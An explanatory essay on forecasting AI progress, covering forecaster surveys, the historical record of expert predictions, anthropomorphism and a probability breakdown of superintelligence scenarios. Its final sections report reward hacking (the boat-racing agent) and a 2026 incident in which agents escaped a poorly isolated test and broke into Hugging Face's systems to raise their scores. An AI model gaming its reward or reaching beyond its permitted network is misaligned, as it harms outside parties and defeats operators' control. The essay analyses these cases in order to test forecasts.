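| Metaculus users, October 2026 | "General" AI, with a two-hour Turing test and the model car | November 2030 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all non-physical occupations, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
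| AI researchers, 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Same as for the superforecasters | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The forecasts in the table differ in who answered and when, as well as in wording. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. It also cites 33 superforecasters who, in 2022, before ChatGPT, considered the same definition of AGI as Metaculus. Their median forecast gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048.

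Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take to follow weak AGI, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding that to the date for "weakly general" AI gives January 2030, ten months before the date for the first "general" system. The sum is approximate because the medians come from different groups of forecasters. Still, superintelligence could come first, since one that nobody had connected to a robot or disguised as a person would not yet count as "general".

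Forecast dates can also shift a long way while the question's wording stays the same. Soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the date for the stronger system had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. It stood at July 2032 in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and has since moved to November 2030.

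### The record of expert judgment

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 past statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years ahead, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. Because that distance stayed the same for half a century, it probably depended more on the forecasters than on the machines. A date twenty years away is soon enough to interest people and late enough to spare the forecaster embarrassment if it proves wrong.

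Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Their most quoted result, that experts' predicted dates looked just like non-experts', was wrong. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

Their explanation for poor forecasts doesn't depend on that comparison. People become good at judgments when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts that AGI will arrive in 2050 may never find out.

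Forecasts for a single year provide some of the missing feedback, and the results so far are mixed. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who made predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care. The median respondent expected AI to surpass humans at every cognitive task by 2030. Many respondents may have started from similar views, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way of tracking something like the outlook of *AI 2027*.

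Other experts have been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems in a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute says that scores published after the survey closed suggest a substantial underestimate. This is some reason to think the same panel's date of 2050 may be too late, but a programming test covers far less than every non-physical occupation.

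### Human motives and even abilities

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so we expect someone who can prove hard theorems to manage a train timetable, and we are usually right. But this pattern describes people, and applying it to a machine without further evidence is a form of anthropomorphism, even if nobody attributes feelings to the machine.

The assumption can make forecasts too bold. Someone who hears that a model has reached "PhD level" may predict that it will soon do whatever a person with a doctorate does, including noticing that an instruction makes no sense. It can also make forecasts too cautious. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that AI will need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively, and that people are still better at things like multitasking. He may be right about that, but a system could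 transform software or hack banks without being good at multitasking.

Superintelligence is often defined as if it were the top of a scale on which all abilities rise together. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, describes it in a petition quoted by CBS News as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The charge of anthropomorphism applies as much to a prediction that nothing serious will happen until AI meets this definition as to a prediction that AI will meet it next year.

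One of Newport's readers tried to prove that superintelligence is impossible. He argued that a machine that never makes mistakes and surpasses people at every problem would have to settle logical questions that no machine can settle. His argument draws on a disputed claim by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human reasoning isn't bound by the same limits. Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only a machine of that kind. He accepts that machines that merely make fewer mistakes than people could outperform them at most economically valuable work, which would be enough to change the world.

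Forecasts that rely on human motives are weaker still. People can predict each other's behaviour by assuming hunger, pride and fear of death, because evolution gave everyone much the same motives. A forecaster who assumes a machine has these motives has to show that something in its design or training would produce them.

### The odds of the whole picture

The God-in-a-box image combines five claims about an AI: it is a single mind, it has unlimited knowledge, it has unlimited power, it is kept in a container, and it has human-like wants. Each added claim makes the whole story less probable or, at best, leaves its probability unchanged. The full story can still feel more plausible than a bare statement, because each detail helps to explain the others.

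Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first claim has a probability of 0.7 and that each later claim has a probability of 0.7 if the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five are true is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

Someone who finds each claim in the image fairly likely should therefore put the odds at about five to one against all of them being true. If each claim had a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them are true would be 0.59.

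A critic can abuse this method by dividing almost any prediction into enough steps, each with a modest probability, to make it look unlikely. Each later probability also has to assume that the earlier claims are true. If a machine had unlimited knowledge, it would be much more likely to have unlimited power, and 0.7 might be too low.

A low figure for the whole image doesn't put a limit on the probability of harm. Suppose that the chance of serious harm is 0.5 if the image is accurate and 0.2 if it isn't. The total is

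0.17 × 0.5 + 0.83 × 0.2 ≈ 0.085 + 0.166 ≈ 0.25.

With these invented numbers, about two-thirds of the danger comes from cases in which the image is wrong. A group of programs with ordinary knowledge and no common mind might shut down a payment system. Rapid change requires even less, because many jobs could change within a few years if machines became as good as an average engineer at designing software and cost very little to copy. No machine would have to be omniscient or want anything. Newport can therefore consistently reject superintelligence and still expect agents to cause damage.

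### Hatred, kindness and no desires at all

Critics of anthropomorphism most like to attack the prediction that AI will hate us. They are right that this prediction needs evidence, but the prediction that AI will be kind needs just as much. A model may write gently to a bereaved user because people write gently in that situation. That gentleness is weak evidence of how the same model will act as an agent when it can finish a job faster by deleting somebody's files.

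A third prediction, that the machine is safe because it has no desires, sounds more scientific but wrongly assumes that only a creature with desires can do serious harm. Murder requires a desire, but accidents can be just as deadly without one. In 2018 and 2019, a flight-control program with no desires repeatedly pushed down the nose of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft because a sensor had given a false reading. Two planes crashed and 346 people died.

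The prediction that a machine will be safe because it has no desires resembles anthropocentric bias, since it depends on the assumption that a machine can cause harm only in the way humans usually do. Whether the machine has desires may matter for how we should treat it, but to judge its safety, a forecaster needs to know what it does when its instructions conflict, when nobody is watching, and when the permitted way of finishing a task is blocked.

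The charge of anthropomorphism is harder to apply to forecasts about language models. Yudkowsky's warning about alien minds assumed that an AI would share none of our history, but these models learn from human writing, including many stories in which a machine resists being switched off. From that training text, a forecaster might reasonably predict that a model will sometimes behave similarly, without assuming that it is afraid. The forecaster could test the prediction by training one model with those stories and another without them.

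A forecast that a model will be kind can also have good support. Helpful behaviour in thousands of varied and difficult tests is evidence that the model will behave helpfully in similar conditions. The evidence weakens as the conditions change. Someone who says the model "is kind" may forget this, because we expect a kind person to stay kind in a new job.

### An attack described without feelings

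CBS News wrote that a model tested by OpenAI "went rogue" in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The phrase suggests a servant who rebels. A plainer description is that hundreds of agents got out of a badly isolated test and into another company's systems while looking for ways to raise their scores.

The plain description supports the forecast that when a task rewards a score, some agents will pursue it in ways the operators didn't intend, and will find more of these ways as they become more capable. Researchers knew of simple cases long before 2026. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles and repeatedly hitting the same targets. The game awarded points for hitting targets and not for finishing the race, which explains the behaviour without assuming that the program disliked racing.

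Experimenters can check such a forecast by changing the reward. Suppose 60 of 1,000 agents leave the permitted network when doing so can raise their score, but only 5 of 1,000 leave when it can't. The chance of a higher score would then explain most of the departures. If 60 still left when it couldn't raise their score, the experimenters would have to look for another cause, such as confusing instructions or habits learned in earlier training.

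One of Newport's readers objects even to the word "agent". He says that scripts start the system, that the AI rewrites scripts as it works, and that it has only as much agency as people put into it. His complaint is a fair warning against treating the name as evidence of intentions, as is McDermott's advice to call a program G0034. But renaming the system doesn't change the forecast, because a thousand copies of G0034 with the same score to raise and the same gap in the network would be just as likely to attack Hugging Face. The people responsible for them would still have to close that gap.
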